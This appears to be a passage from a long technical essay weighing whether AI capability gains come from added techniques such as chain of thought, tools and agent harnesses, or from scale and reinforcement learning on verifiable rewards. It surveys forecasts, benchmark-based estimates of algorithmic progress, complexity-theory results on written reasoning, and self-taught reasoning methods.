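Christiano expected AI systems to imitate the steps of human thinking and combine them. He offered to bet on "increasingly wide gaps" between a model's snap judgements, its written reasoning and its use of tools. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences", probably smaller than those from training on human feedback. Habryka expected reinforcement learning on complicated tasks to increase and to matter a lot, and he thought models would come to do more of their reasoning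 internally.

Another commenter, taking a middle position, argued that end-to-end training might win eventually, but that training is expensive and running a model is cheap, so for many tasks someone will first build a clumsy harness that does the job passably. His example was Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had shown that removing parts of its harness made it worse. Habryka suspected that such harnesses were popular because outsiders had no access to the training, and that OpenAI would simply use reinforcement learning.

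The first half of Christiano's forecast has done well. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. DeepSeek-V3, which mostly answers directly, scores 133.1, while DeepSeek-R1, which came out a month later and reasons at length, scores 139.7. In spring 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant, a version built for quick answers, scored 143.6. The gap grew from about 7 points to 15, although the two versions of GPT-5.5 may differ in more than their reasoning. It hasn't widened uniformly, since a pair of Qwen models from July 2025 differ by just under 6 points. The index doesn't measure the effect of tools separately.

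The second half of Christiano's prediction was wrong. DeepSeek got most of R1's improvement from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, the kind of optimisation he expected to matter little. On Epoch AI's figures, models without this sort of reasoning gained about 6 points a year, so the step from V3 to R1 was worth more than a year of ordinary progress. Habryka was right about this. But reasoning models still do much of their work in text, and Christiano had also predicted that reinforcement learning would keep producing steps that look comprehensible to people. He was wrong to treat the technique and the training as alternatives, because the training made the technique powerful.

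### Putting a number on a technique

It is hard to compare a technique that adds seven points on a mathematics test with one that adds four on a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert both into training computation:

1. Train a model with computation C and measure its performance, p.
2. Add the technique and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that would bring a model without the technique to p*.
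4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a mathematics test, or 47% when it writes out its reasoning, and that without written reasoning each tenfold increase in training computation adds 10 points. Gaining 7 points from scale alone would take about 5 times as much training computation (10^0.7), so the compute-equivalent gain from written reasoning is about 5.

If a tenfold increase added only 4 points, the same technique would have a gain of 10^1.75, or about 56. A large gain can therefore mean either that the technique is very good or that scale does little for that task.

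Davidson and colleagues did no experiments of their own and worked from published results. Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so they put Toolformer's gain at more than 20. Some of their other estimates were:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of running the model |
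|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that plans, remembers and retries | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Training on instructions and human preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | about 0.3% | unchanged |

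In 2023 this was a strong argument for techniques, since most of those in the study improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, at under 1% of the cost of training. But the gains mostly apply to particular tasks, whereas more pretraining tends to help on all of them. The comparisons are also rough. Toolformer and GPT-3 differ in their training data as well as their tools, which may explain some of the difference in performance. The 3,900 figure mainly reflects how little scale alone improves instruction following.

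These numbers come from the GPT-3 generation of models and are not a reliable guide to current ones. Davidson and colleagues noted that many techniques work only once a model is large enough, and that written reasoning helps larger models more. They could not say how the gains would change with further scale, or how much several techniques would achieve together.

### Separating algorithms from scale

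Newer models use both more computation and better methods, so it is hard to tell how much each has contributed to progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) separated the two by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of published language models. They concluded that in the decade or so to 2023, better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000. The computation used grew by a factor of roughly 10 million over the same period.

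Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out what those algorithms were. They trained small transformers, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more computation the network needed to predict text equally well. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes since the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries a running summary forward, together improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for three things they hadn't tested, including better data, brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

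They found most of it by making the networks larger. The part of a network's prediction error that training can remove falls roughly as a power of the computation C. Write it as A·C^(−a) for an LSTM and B·C^(−b) for a transformer. If the transformer matches the LSTM with computation C/f, then

B·(C/f)^(−b) = A·C^(−a), which gives f = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b).

If a and b are equal, f is the same at every scale, but if the transformer's error falls faster (b greater than a), f grows with C. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 levels of training computation. They estimated a factor of 352 from the switch to transformers and 3.7 from a better division of computation between larger networks and more text. Smaller improvements brought the total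 to 3,360. The two big changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply become terms that add.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the reference model. Training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, and with an exponent (1 − a/b) of about 0.35, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year even if nobody invents anything. The mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token, has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. Measured against the ordinary transformer, the same models show no growth. Small developers also gain much less than large ones. At 10^16 operations, a tiny training run, the decade's progress might amount to only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in chips.

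For pretraining up to 2023, this is evidence against the idea that progress came from many small tricks adding up. One general design produced most of the gain, and its advantage grew with computation, much as Sutton would expect. Somebody still had to invent that design, and at small scale it could have looked like a modest improvement. However, the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning it.

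The study also leaves out most of what Ng describes. It doesn't test changes to the training data or cover reasoning models, reinforcement learning or harnesses. For data, Gundlach and colleagues use an earlier estimate that most historical web datasets are within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. They also cite a September 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, whose thesis would support Ng's argument.

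### Why the estimates differ

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress by what models can do rather than by how well they predict text. They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that

score = σ(α(c − d)),

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores at once puts every model on the same scale, including models that never took the same test. The method is also the basis of Epoch AI's index.

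To subtract the effect of scale, Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's capability is c = k·ln F + b, where F is the training computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they looked at families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, since within a family only F changes. They had enough data for just three families, all from Meta, and the average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

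The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from a factor of 1 a year (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. For two of the Meta families, k is about 0.2 and the estimates are factors of 4 and 5 a year. For the third, k is 0.12, so less of the progress is attributed to scale and more to algorithms, and the estimate rises to 20. Ho and colleagues distrust that family but found no good reason to exclude it. If one tracks the models with the best algorithms for their time rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate is 9.

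By comparison, the 2024 study implies about 2.8 times a year and Gundlach and colleagues about 2.1. Part of the difference comes from what each study measures. Benchmark scores reflect everything developers do after pretraining and any data they prepared with the tested subjects in mind, so they should show faster progress than measures based on predicting text. The studies also cover different years. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the link between scale and date biases the 2024 result, and that correcting for this might reduce the total by a factor of ten. Another problem is that Ho and colleagues assume better algorithms help equally at every scale, an assumption Gundlach and colleagues reject.

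The results of these studies range from 1 to 50, so they can't settle whether techniques or scale contributed more, but they make it hard to believe that computation alone produced the progress.

### The change of slope in 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted the progress of the leading models with a line that could bend once, and it bent in April 2024. The slope nearly doubled, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. Epoch AI puts this at roughly 8 points a year before the bend and 15 after on its own index. This is weak evidence by itself, because the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. But Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans.

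OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the bend. That makes the bend hard to explain by reasoning models, though they are the obvious explanation.

The method could have put the bend too early, because a line that can bend but not jump may have to start climbing before a jump to reach it. o1-mini scored 136.6, when the best earlier model had 130.0. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for jumps. It tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

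Reasoning models can't explain all of the speedup, however, because other models seem to have improved faster too. In Epoch AI's table, the best score for a model without reasoning rose only from 126.2 in March 2023 to 126.5 in February 2024. A year later GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, a gain of 11 points in twelve months, compared with an average of 6. Much of that gain came before o1 or within a few months of it. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the exact timing is unreliable, but the pattern is consistent with a real change in the spring of 2024 that had some other cause. Better data is a plausible cause, though the table can't confirm it.

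It is also unclear which part of "reasoning models" to credit for their gains. Epoch AI's analysts point out that heavier use of reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though the models cost much more to run. Their estimate covers all three changes together, so supporters of added techniques can credit the written reasoning, while supporters of general methods can credit the learning and computation.

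The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI's analysts suggest developers have not trained for. The analysts have only about a year of earlier data on WeirdML, so they could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers have put in the most work and a program can check the answers.

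## The case that the techniques have a general theory

When researchers first had existing models write out their reasoning to get better answers, nobody had a theory of why it worked. Researchers have since developed much of a theory. It covers what a transformer can compute with and without written steps, what a transformer gains from a memory or a code interpreter, and how it could learn its own steps from correct answers alone. This work is the main support for the third of the four positions in the dispute.

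### A change to the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the examples in the prompt, not the models' weights. A standard prompt at the time contained a few questions with their answers, followed by the question to solve. They added a few sentences of working before the answer in each of eight examples. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%.

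The gain depended heavily on model size. GPT-3, a smaller model, rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. A 20-billion-parameter model's score hardly changed, and a 420-million-parameter model's fell from 2.6% to 0.4%, because small models wrote fluent reasoning steps that made no sense.

Wei and colleagues also tested possible causes of the improvement. Having the model write only an equation before the answer helped little on GSM8K. Having it write a row of dots as long as the equation did no better than answering directly, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Putting the working after the answer did not help either, which suggests that the examples did more than prompt the model to recall relevant knowledge.

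Writing the examples still took skill. On a task about coin flips, a model scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two authors could not write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote examples that worked perfectly.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", and used it unchanged on every task. A version of GPT-3 went from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier arithmetic test. Eight worked examples did better, at 48.7% and 93.0%, but someone had to write them. On a test of common sense, adding the sentence lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. The size of some gains depends on the baseline prompt. On coin flips, the score rose from 12.8% to 91.4%, but a differently worded prompt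 for a direct answer scored 53.8%.

Nye and colleagues had the idea before either team. In 2021 they trained models to use a "scratchpad" for intermediate results. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a bibliography by the writer Gwern Branwen, includes a 2026 article by Reisner titled *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Each layer of a transformer needs the output of the layer below, so a model that answers at once has to fit every step of a sequential calculation into its layers. Complexity theorists describe this kind of limit with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its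 numbers grows no faster than log n.

Feng and colleagues, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), applied this to two school exercises, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. A transformer of fixed depth would have to grow faster than any power of the input length to give the answer directly. But a transformer of constant size can write out the full solution, including the answer, with five layers for the expressions and four for the equations.

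Two later papers examine how a transformer's computational power grows with the amount it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lets numerical precision grow with log n. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also covers fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware.

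| Written steps for an input of length n | Precision growing with log n (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Fixed precision (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within TC⁰ | Within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates |
| About log n | Within L, the problems solvable with about log n of working memory | Still within AC⁰ |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, and somewhat more | Any circuit with about n gates |
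| Any power of n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time | Exactly P/poly, which is like P but allows a different network for each input length |

A few written steps therefore add very little, and a number proportional to the length of the input adds a lot. Writing CoT(t) for the problems that a transformer can solve with t written steps, Merrill and Sabharwal's general result is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n).

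The left side means that t written steps are enough to compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute in t steps. The right side means that they are not enough to compute anything that requires more than about t + log n cells of memory.

Li and colleagues' proof shows how writing out intermediate results helps a transformer. The gates of any circuit can be numbered so that each comes after its inputs. The transformer writes one token per gate, in that order, giving the gate's value. At each step, attention fetches the values of the next gate's two inputs from the earlier text, and the rest of the layer computes the gate. Each written result is fed back in at the first layer, so the next calculation can use all the layers again. Dots can't carry results this way because they are the same whatever the network has computed, and Li and colleagues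 offer this as the explanation for Wei's result with dots.

Some of this rests on conjectures. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n, or even ruled out that TC⁰ contains all of P. Almost all complexity theorists believe that these classes differ, but if they are wrong, the claimed advantage of written steps at growing precision disappears. The advantage at fixed precision doesn't need a conjecture, because mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which is easy with written steps.

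The constructions are also idealised. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer spreads its attention evenly over the best matches, ignores everything else, and normalises its internal numbers in a slightly unusual way. But the August 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* finds that essentially all known results for transformers without written steps put them inside TC⁰, so the general picture does not seem to depend on one paper's choices.

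### Five cups and a thousand swaps

Put cups A to E in a row, with a ball under A, and swap two positions at a time. If the model writes the arrangement after each swap, its working looks like this:

- Start: A B C D E
- Swap 1 and 2: B A C D E
- Swap 2 and 5: B E C D A
- Swap 1 and 3: C E B D A
- Swap 4 and 5: C E B A D

The ball ends up in fourth place. Each line depends only on the line above it and one swap, so the thousandth line is no harder to write than the first. A thousand swaps take about 5,000 tokens, if each letter is one token.

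Now suppose the model has to answer at once. Its input contains all the swaps, but whether a swap moves the ball depends on where the ball is at the time. David Barrington proved in 1986 that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no model with a fixed number of layers can handle series of every length.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task, using arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. With the steps, the networks solved it. The steps also give a network more labels to learn from, so they trained a third set of networks to predict the same intermediate arrangements without reading them back. These failed too, so the improvement came from reading the steps, not just from the extra labels.

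The theorem applies as the series grows without limit. At realistic lengths, a network could combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, turning 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements. Ten rounds of this reduce them to one, and twenty rounds are enough for a million swaps. A network with a hundred layers might have room for that. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) proves something similar for a different task, which needs written steps at constant depth but none if the depth grows with log n. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a large current model from tracking a few hundred swaps without written steps, though it is unclear whether training would find the pairing method.

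The theorem also applies only to five or more cups. With three or four, a network of fixed depth could in principle use a shortcut that works for a series of any length. Kojima and colleagues tested their sentence on a task with three shuffled objects. Their model scored 31.3% without written steps, slightly worse than chance, and 52.4% with them. Written steps therefore helped a lot on a problem where the theorem doesn't show they are necessary, probably because a step-by-step method is easier to learn than the shortcut.

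### Tools and memory

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If it always gives the same output for the same text, it is equivalent to a machine with a finite, though enormous, number of states, and no such machine can solve certain simple problems for inputs of every length. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) showed that an external memory removes this limit.

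He connected a version of PaLM to a dictionary that stores values under names. A short program fetches a prompt from the dictionary, inserts any stored values that the prompt refers to, sends it to the model, looks in the reply for assignments such as i+=1, and carries them out. It repeats this until the next prompt is the word "halt". He limited the program to simple pattern matching so that nobody could attribute the result to the program instead of the model.

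Schuurmans then wrote one prompt for each of the 15 states of a known universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, then goes to state B if the symbol was 0 or stays in A if it was 1. The tape has only two symbols, so at most thirty different prompts need checking. If the model answers all of them correctly, the system can run any computation with no change to the model's weights.

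A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), did without the external memory. The model's own output serves as the memory, as long as the model keeps adding text at one end and reading from the other.

This kind of universality is easy to get, because the model only has to apply a thirty-entry table that the prompts contain. The results establish that a loop with memory can in principle do things that a single call cannot, but they don't show that a model would organise its memory sensibly if it had to decide what to store.

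The theory of looking things up is closer to practice. Houliston and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compared storing facts in weights with retrieving them. The limit on storage comes from counting. Suppose there are N unrelated facts, each with V possible values. There are V^N possible sets of facts, and a network with P parameters of b bits each has only 2^(bP) possible settings, so it needs

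bP ≥ N log₂ V.

Memorising a billion facts with a thousand possible values each takes about ten billion bits, and more in practice because training never stores facts with perfect efficiency. A model that queries a database has to learn only how to form the query and copy the result, and the size of that task doesn't depend on the number of facts. In Houliston and colleagues' experiments, models that could query a database recalled facts better than models that memorised them. Teaching pretrained models to use tools also worked better than training new facts into their weights.

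This argument applies to facts that can't be worked out from one another. A model does not need to store every sum of two numbers, because it can learn to add. It also needs enough knowledge in its weights to detect that a fact is missing and form a query for it.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, made a similar argument for code. A loop in a program takes about the same number of tokens whether it runs ten times or a million, but working through the steps in text takes more tokens with every repetition. Under any limit on length, a model with an interpreter can therefore use methods that a model restricted to text cannot. They proved that the tool strictly enlarges the set of solutions the model can reach, and on hard mathematics problems they found higher pass@k with a Python interpreter than without one. The gain extended to problems that depend more on insight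 than on heavy calculation. A program of a few lines could solve the cups problem, but unless the interpreter could read the thousand swaps from the question, the model would have to copy them all into the program without a mistake.

### Reasoning as a hidden variable

These results describe what written steps and tools make possible. They don't explain where good steps come from. Statisticians have a standard way of treating something that affects the data but that nobody has recorded, which is to call it a hidden variable and sum over all its possible values. Let x be a question, y the correct answer and z the text in between. Then

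p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x, z).

The first factor is the probability that the model writes z, and the second is the probability that it then gives the right answer. The training data contain x and y but not z. Training should make p(y|x) large, so it needs the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises log p(y|x) fastest:

∇ log p(y|x) = (1/p(y|x)) Σ_z ∇[p(z|x) p(y|x, z)]

= Σ_z [p(z|x) p(y|x, z) / p(y|x)] ∇ log[p(z|x) p(y|x, z)]

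= Σ_z p(z|x, y) ∇ log[p(z|x) p(y|x, z)].

The second line uses ∇f = f ∇ log f, and the third uses Bayes' rule. The result is ordinary training on written-out solutions, with each solution z weighted by p(z|x, y), the probability that the model wrote z given that the answer was right.

No one can sum over every possible text, but sampling from p(z|x, y) is simple. Let the model attempt the question at random, and keep only the attempts that end in the correct answer. Take four-digit multiplication again, and suppose that a model does it in three ways:

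| Method | Share of all attempts | Correct | Share of correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 70% | 1% | 3% |
| Longhand | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Calculator | 5% | 98% | 24% |

The model is right 21% of the time. If it learns to choose its methods in the proportions shown in the last column, without getting better at any of them, it will be right 67% of the time. Another round raises the calculator's share to 35%, and that share keeps rising in later rounds.

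In this example, writing and tool use are the same learning problem. If z contains a calculator call and the calculator's output, p(z|x) is the product of the probabilities of the model's tokens and of that output. The calculator doesn't depend on the model's weights, so its factor drops out of the gradient of log p(z|x). The same rule therefore teaches the model to write steps, to decide when to call the tool, and to use the output.

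STaR, short for "self-taught reasoner", approximates this calculation. Zelikman and colleagues (2022) described it in *STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning*, and it works as follows:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it attempt every question in the training set.
2. Keep the attempts with correct final answers.
3. For each question it got wrong, reveal the correct answer, ask for working that leads to it, and keep the working if it gets there.
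4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, with the revealed answers removed, and start again with the improved model.

Step 2 is the sampling method just described, with some shortcuts. STaR takes the model's most probable continuation instead of a random one, so it may never sample an unusual method that works. It also drops questions the model fails. If the model has a probability p(y|x) of solving a question on one random attempt, the question contributes on average p(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x), which equals ∇p(y|x). Up to an overall scale, STaR therefore raises the expected number of correct answers, as policy-gradient reinforcement learning does with a reward of 1 for each. A question the model solves one time in twenty gets a twentieth of the weight that the exact formula would give it.

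Step 3 brings the hard questions back, but less rigorously, because text that a model writes after being given the answer is not a sample from p(z|x, y). It may also be a justification that would never have led anyone to the answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan et al., 2023) stays closer to the formula. Its method stores a successful attempt for each question and replaces it when the model finds another, so a hard question stays in training once the model has solved it.

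Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on a model with six billion parameters. The model scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly. This nearly matched the score of a model about thirty times larger. On GSM8K it scored only 10.7%, up from 5.8%.

The derivation is good evidence for the third position. It produces a recognisable training method from one line of probability and covers tools without extra assumptions, though people still choose the format and the tools.

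### Learning as saving time

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives the most ambitious version of the theory. It builds on a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973 for any problem whose solutions a program can check. The method runs every possible program in parallel and gives each program p a share of the time equal to 2^−ℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits. If p solves the problem in time t, the search finishes in about 2^ℓ(p) · t. AIXI favours short programs in the same way, but does not account for how long they take to run.

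Levin's search is useless in practice because 2^ℓ(p) is so large. Achille and Soatto's idea is that past experience can shrink it. Let ℓ(p|D) be the length of p when the searcher can refer to data D. The search then speeds up by a factor of

2^(ℓ(p) − ℓ(p|D)).

Searching for a 60-bit program without data takes about 10¹⁸ times as long as running it. If the data contain enough related material to describe the program in 20 bits, the factor falls to about a million. Each bit of useful information halves the time. Achille and Soatto conclude that the purpose of learning to reason is to find solutions faster, which is a different aim from predicting the data accurately.

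In this theory, pretraining supplies D, written reasoning and tool calls carry out the search, and a verifier recognises success. Achille and Soatto also use the theory to argue against simple scaling. A model with unlimited size and time could solve every task by brute force without understanding anything, so they think developers should penalise the time a model takes.

This puts most of the techniques into one formula, but nobody can calculate ℓ(p|D) for a real task and a real collection of text, for the same reason that nobody can run Solomonoff's method. A developer therefore couldn't use the formula to decide whether to add a search engine or a longer chain of thought.

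### Whether training can find the solution

The results on circuits and Turing machines all show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, as happened with Bai and colleagues' multiplication network. Feng and colleagues proved that a network of constant size can write out arithmetic of any length. But *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) points out that when Feng and colleagues trained networks on expressions with up to 15 numbers, the skill carried over only to expressions with up to 18.

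*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi et al., 2025) analyzes a learner that has to find a rule for producing one token after another, with the last token as the answer. If there are F candidate rules, the number of training examples the learner needs grows with log F and not with the number of steps, because the same rule applies at every step. This is true even if the examples show only questions and answers. But leaving out the steps can make the rule much harder to find. When the rule is a simple weighted vote over earlier tokens and the examples include the steps, each step is a small problem that standard methods solve quickly. Without the steps, no efficient method exists, assuming some widely believed conjectures.

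Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, give an example in which a model must learn the parity of a secret subset of input bits, meaning whether the subset contains an odd or even number of ones. With 100 bits and a secret subset of 16, there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. Gradient-based training relies on small improvements, but here a subset with even one wrong bit predicts no better than chance. If the training examples also show the parity of each pair of secret bits, then of each group of four, and so on, each intermediate result depends on only two earlier ones, and there are just 4,950 pairs of input bits to consider. They proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update if it sees these correct steps.

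These theorems support written steps even more strongly than the circuit theorems do, but they assume that somebody supplies the correct steps. The hidden-variable method is meant to work without supplied steps, but it is poorly suited to parity. A model that writes nonsense and guesses is right half the time, so half the nonsense passes the filter, and the model learns almost nothing from training on it. Zelikman and colleagues warned that STaR has trouble with yes-or-no questions for this reason.

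Long numerical answers are harder to guess, but the model then needs a reasonable method to start with, which was Patel's argument for beginning with human text. The theory therefore explains how to improve reasoning that a model already produces some of the time, but it explains much less about how such reasoning could arise from nothing.

### Explanation after the fact

Wei and Kojima published their work on written steps in 2022, and the first theorems about them in this line of work came in 2023. Schuurmans was also explaining systems that already chained several model calls. A theory developed after a technique can still be correct, but it doesn't show that theory is a good way to find the next one.

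In at least one case, a technique came from theory. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), Abbe and colleagues started from an analysis of which tasks a transformer can learn, and designed an "inductive scratchpad" in which each new state depends only on the question and the previous state, as in the cups example. On some arithmetic tasks, models trained this way handled inputs up to six times longer than those in training. The tasks are small, but the method did better on them than ordinary written steps.

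The theory also predicts that written steps should help on serial problems and do little on problems that a shallow circuit can solve. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that models gained from written steps only on benchmarks it classifies as among the hardest problems in P, and not on those it places in TC⁰, a class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. One model with eight billion parameters gained 59.9 percentage points.

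The classification is doubtful, however. A complexity class describes how a problem's difficulty grows with the size of its input, but a benchmark is a finite list of questions. The paper compares one set of school science questions to a parity problem that transformers supposedly cannot solve at any scale, yet its models scored well on those questions without written steps. Li and colleagues also found that a single layer was enough for parity in practice. A simpler explanation is that the science questions need little calculation and the models already knew most of the answers. The experiment supports the rough idea that written steps help with serial work, but not the particular theorems.

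Under this theory, any method that lets the depth of computation grow with the problem would work, not only written text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that latent reasoning in a network that runs its layers repeatedly is at least as powerful as writing out the same number of steps.

For complete agents, which combine several models and tools, theory has had even less influence. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers rely on "folk intuition, manual design, or even opportunistic chance". The paper describes an agent as a graph. Each node is a model or tool that takes in text and produces text, and arrows show what passes between nodes. A reasoning model is a graph with one node, and a model with a code interpreter is a graph with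 two. One planning agent discussed in the paper has six nodes, for jobs such as breaking down the task, proposing actions and watching for errors. Its designers modelled these nodes on the functions of the prefrontal cortex.

Almost any agent fits this description, so it rules out very little. Liu and colleagues propose choosing the graph by borrowing from psychology and established algorithms. Other researchers have successfully used artificial evolution or reinforcement learning to search for good graphs for a variety of tasks. Liu and colleagues object that such searches are laborious, ignore solutions that people have already found, and need more data than practitioners in fields such as healthcare usually have. Sutton warns against this kind of objection in his essay.

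## The case that scale and checkable rewards are enough

Supporters of the fourth position would rather leave this design work to training. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel described their plan as a bet by the laboratories that training AI systems on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of RL environments will more or less produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. The individual tasks don't matter much, because the laboratories hope that a model trained on enough of them will pick up general skills, such as how to keep making progress on an open-ended job for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity.

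Patel doubts that this will be enough, but he presents the optimists' case fairly. By his estimate, models are about a million times less efficient than people at learning from examples during training. The optimists reply that developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. They say that how fast a model learns within a session matters more, and that this has improved as laboratories have done more RL. They also argue that a model need not keep changing its weights after release. A new employee may need six months to become useful, but a model might one day keep six months of work in the text it reads.

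### Why checking might be enough

A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. Wei, first author of the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, thinks it is becoming one of the most important ideas in AI, now that reinforcement learning works on many kinds of task.

NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, summarises the essay for Chinese readers. The asymmetry sometimes runs the other way, since it can take longer to check every fact in an article than to write it. But people can often make checking easier by preparing in advance, for example by working out an answer key or writing tests for a program. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.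 He has five properties in mind:

- Answers are objectively right or wrong.
- Checking one takes seconds.
- A verifier can check many at once.
- The result closely tracks real quality.
- The score can rank answers, and doesn't only pass or fail them.

This is a forecast more than a law, but the reasoning is sound. RL needs only a score for each attempt, so developers don't have to know how to solve the problem. Scoring against an answer key still limits training to problems that someone has already solved, but scoring with a proof checker or a stopwatch doesn't. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, gives the example of making a program run faster, where the score is clear and a model could in theory keep improving for a very long time. He also argues that with verifiable rewards, the number of tokens people have written no longer limits scaling. That seems right for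 the attempts, which the model writes itself, but developers now need a supply of problems and verifiers.

Games are the main precedent. A program that learns by playing itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it wins about half its games however good it becomes, and the results stay informative. A language model working through a fixed list of problems, by contrast, will learn less from the list as it solves more of it. Besides training, Go programs also needed to search during play. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) contrast the full AlphaGo Zero system, which was superhuman, with the same system without search. A language model's nearest equivalent to this search is a long chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, abandon it and try another.

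### Turning scores into learning

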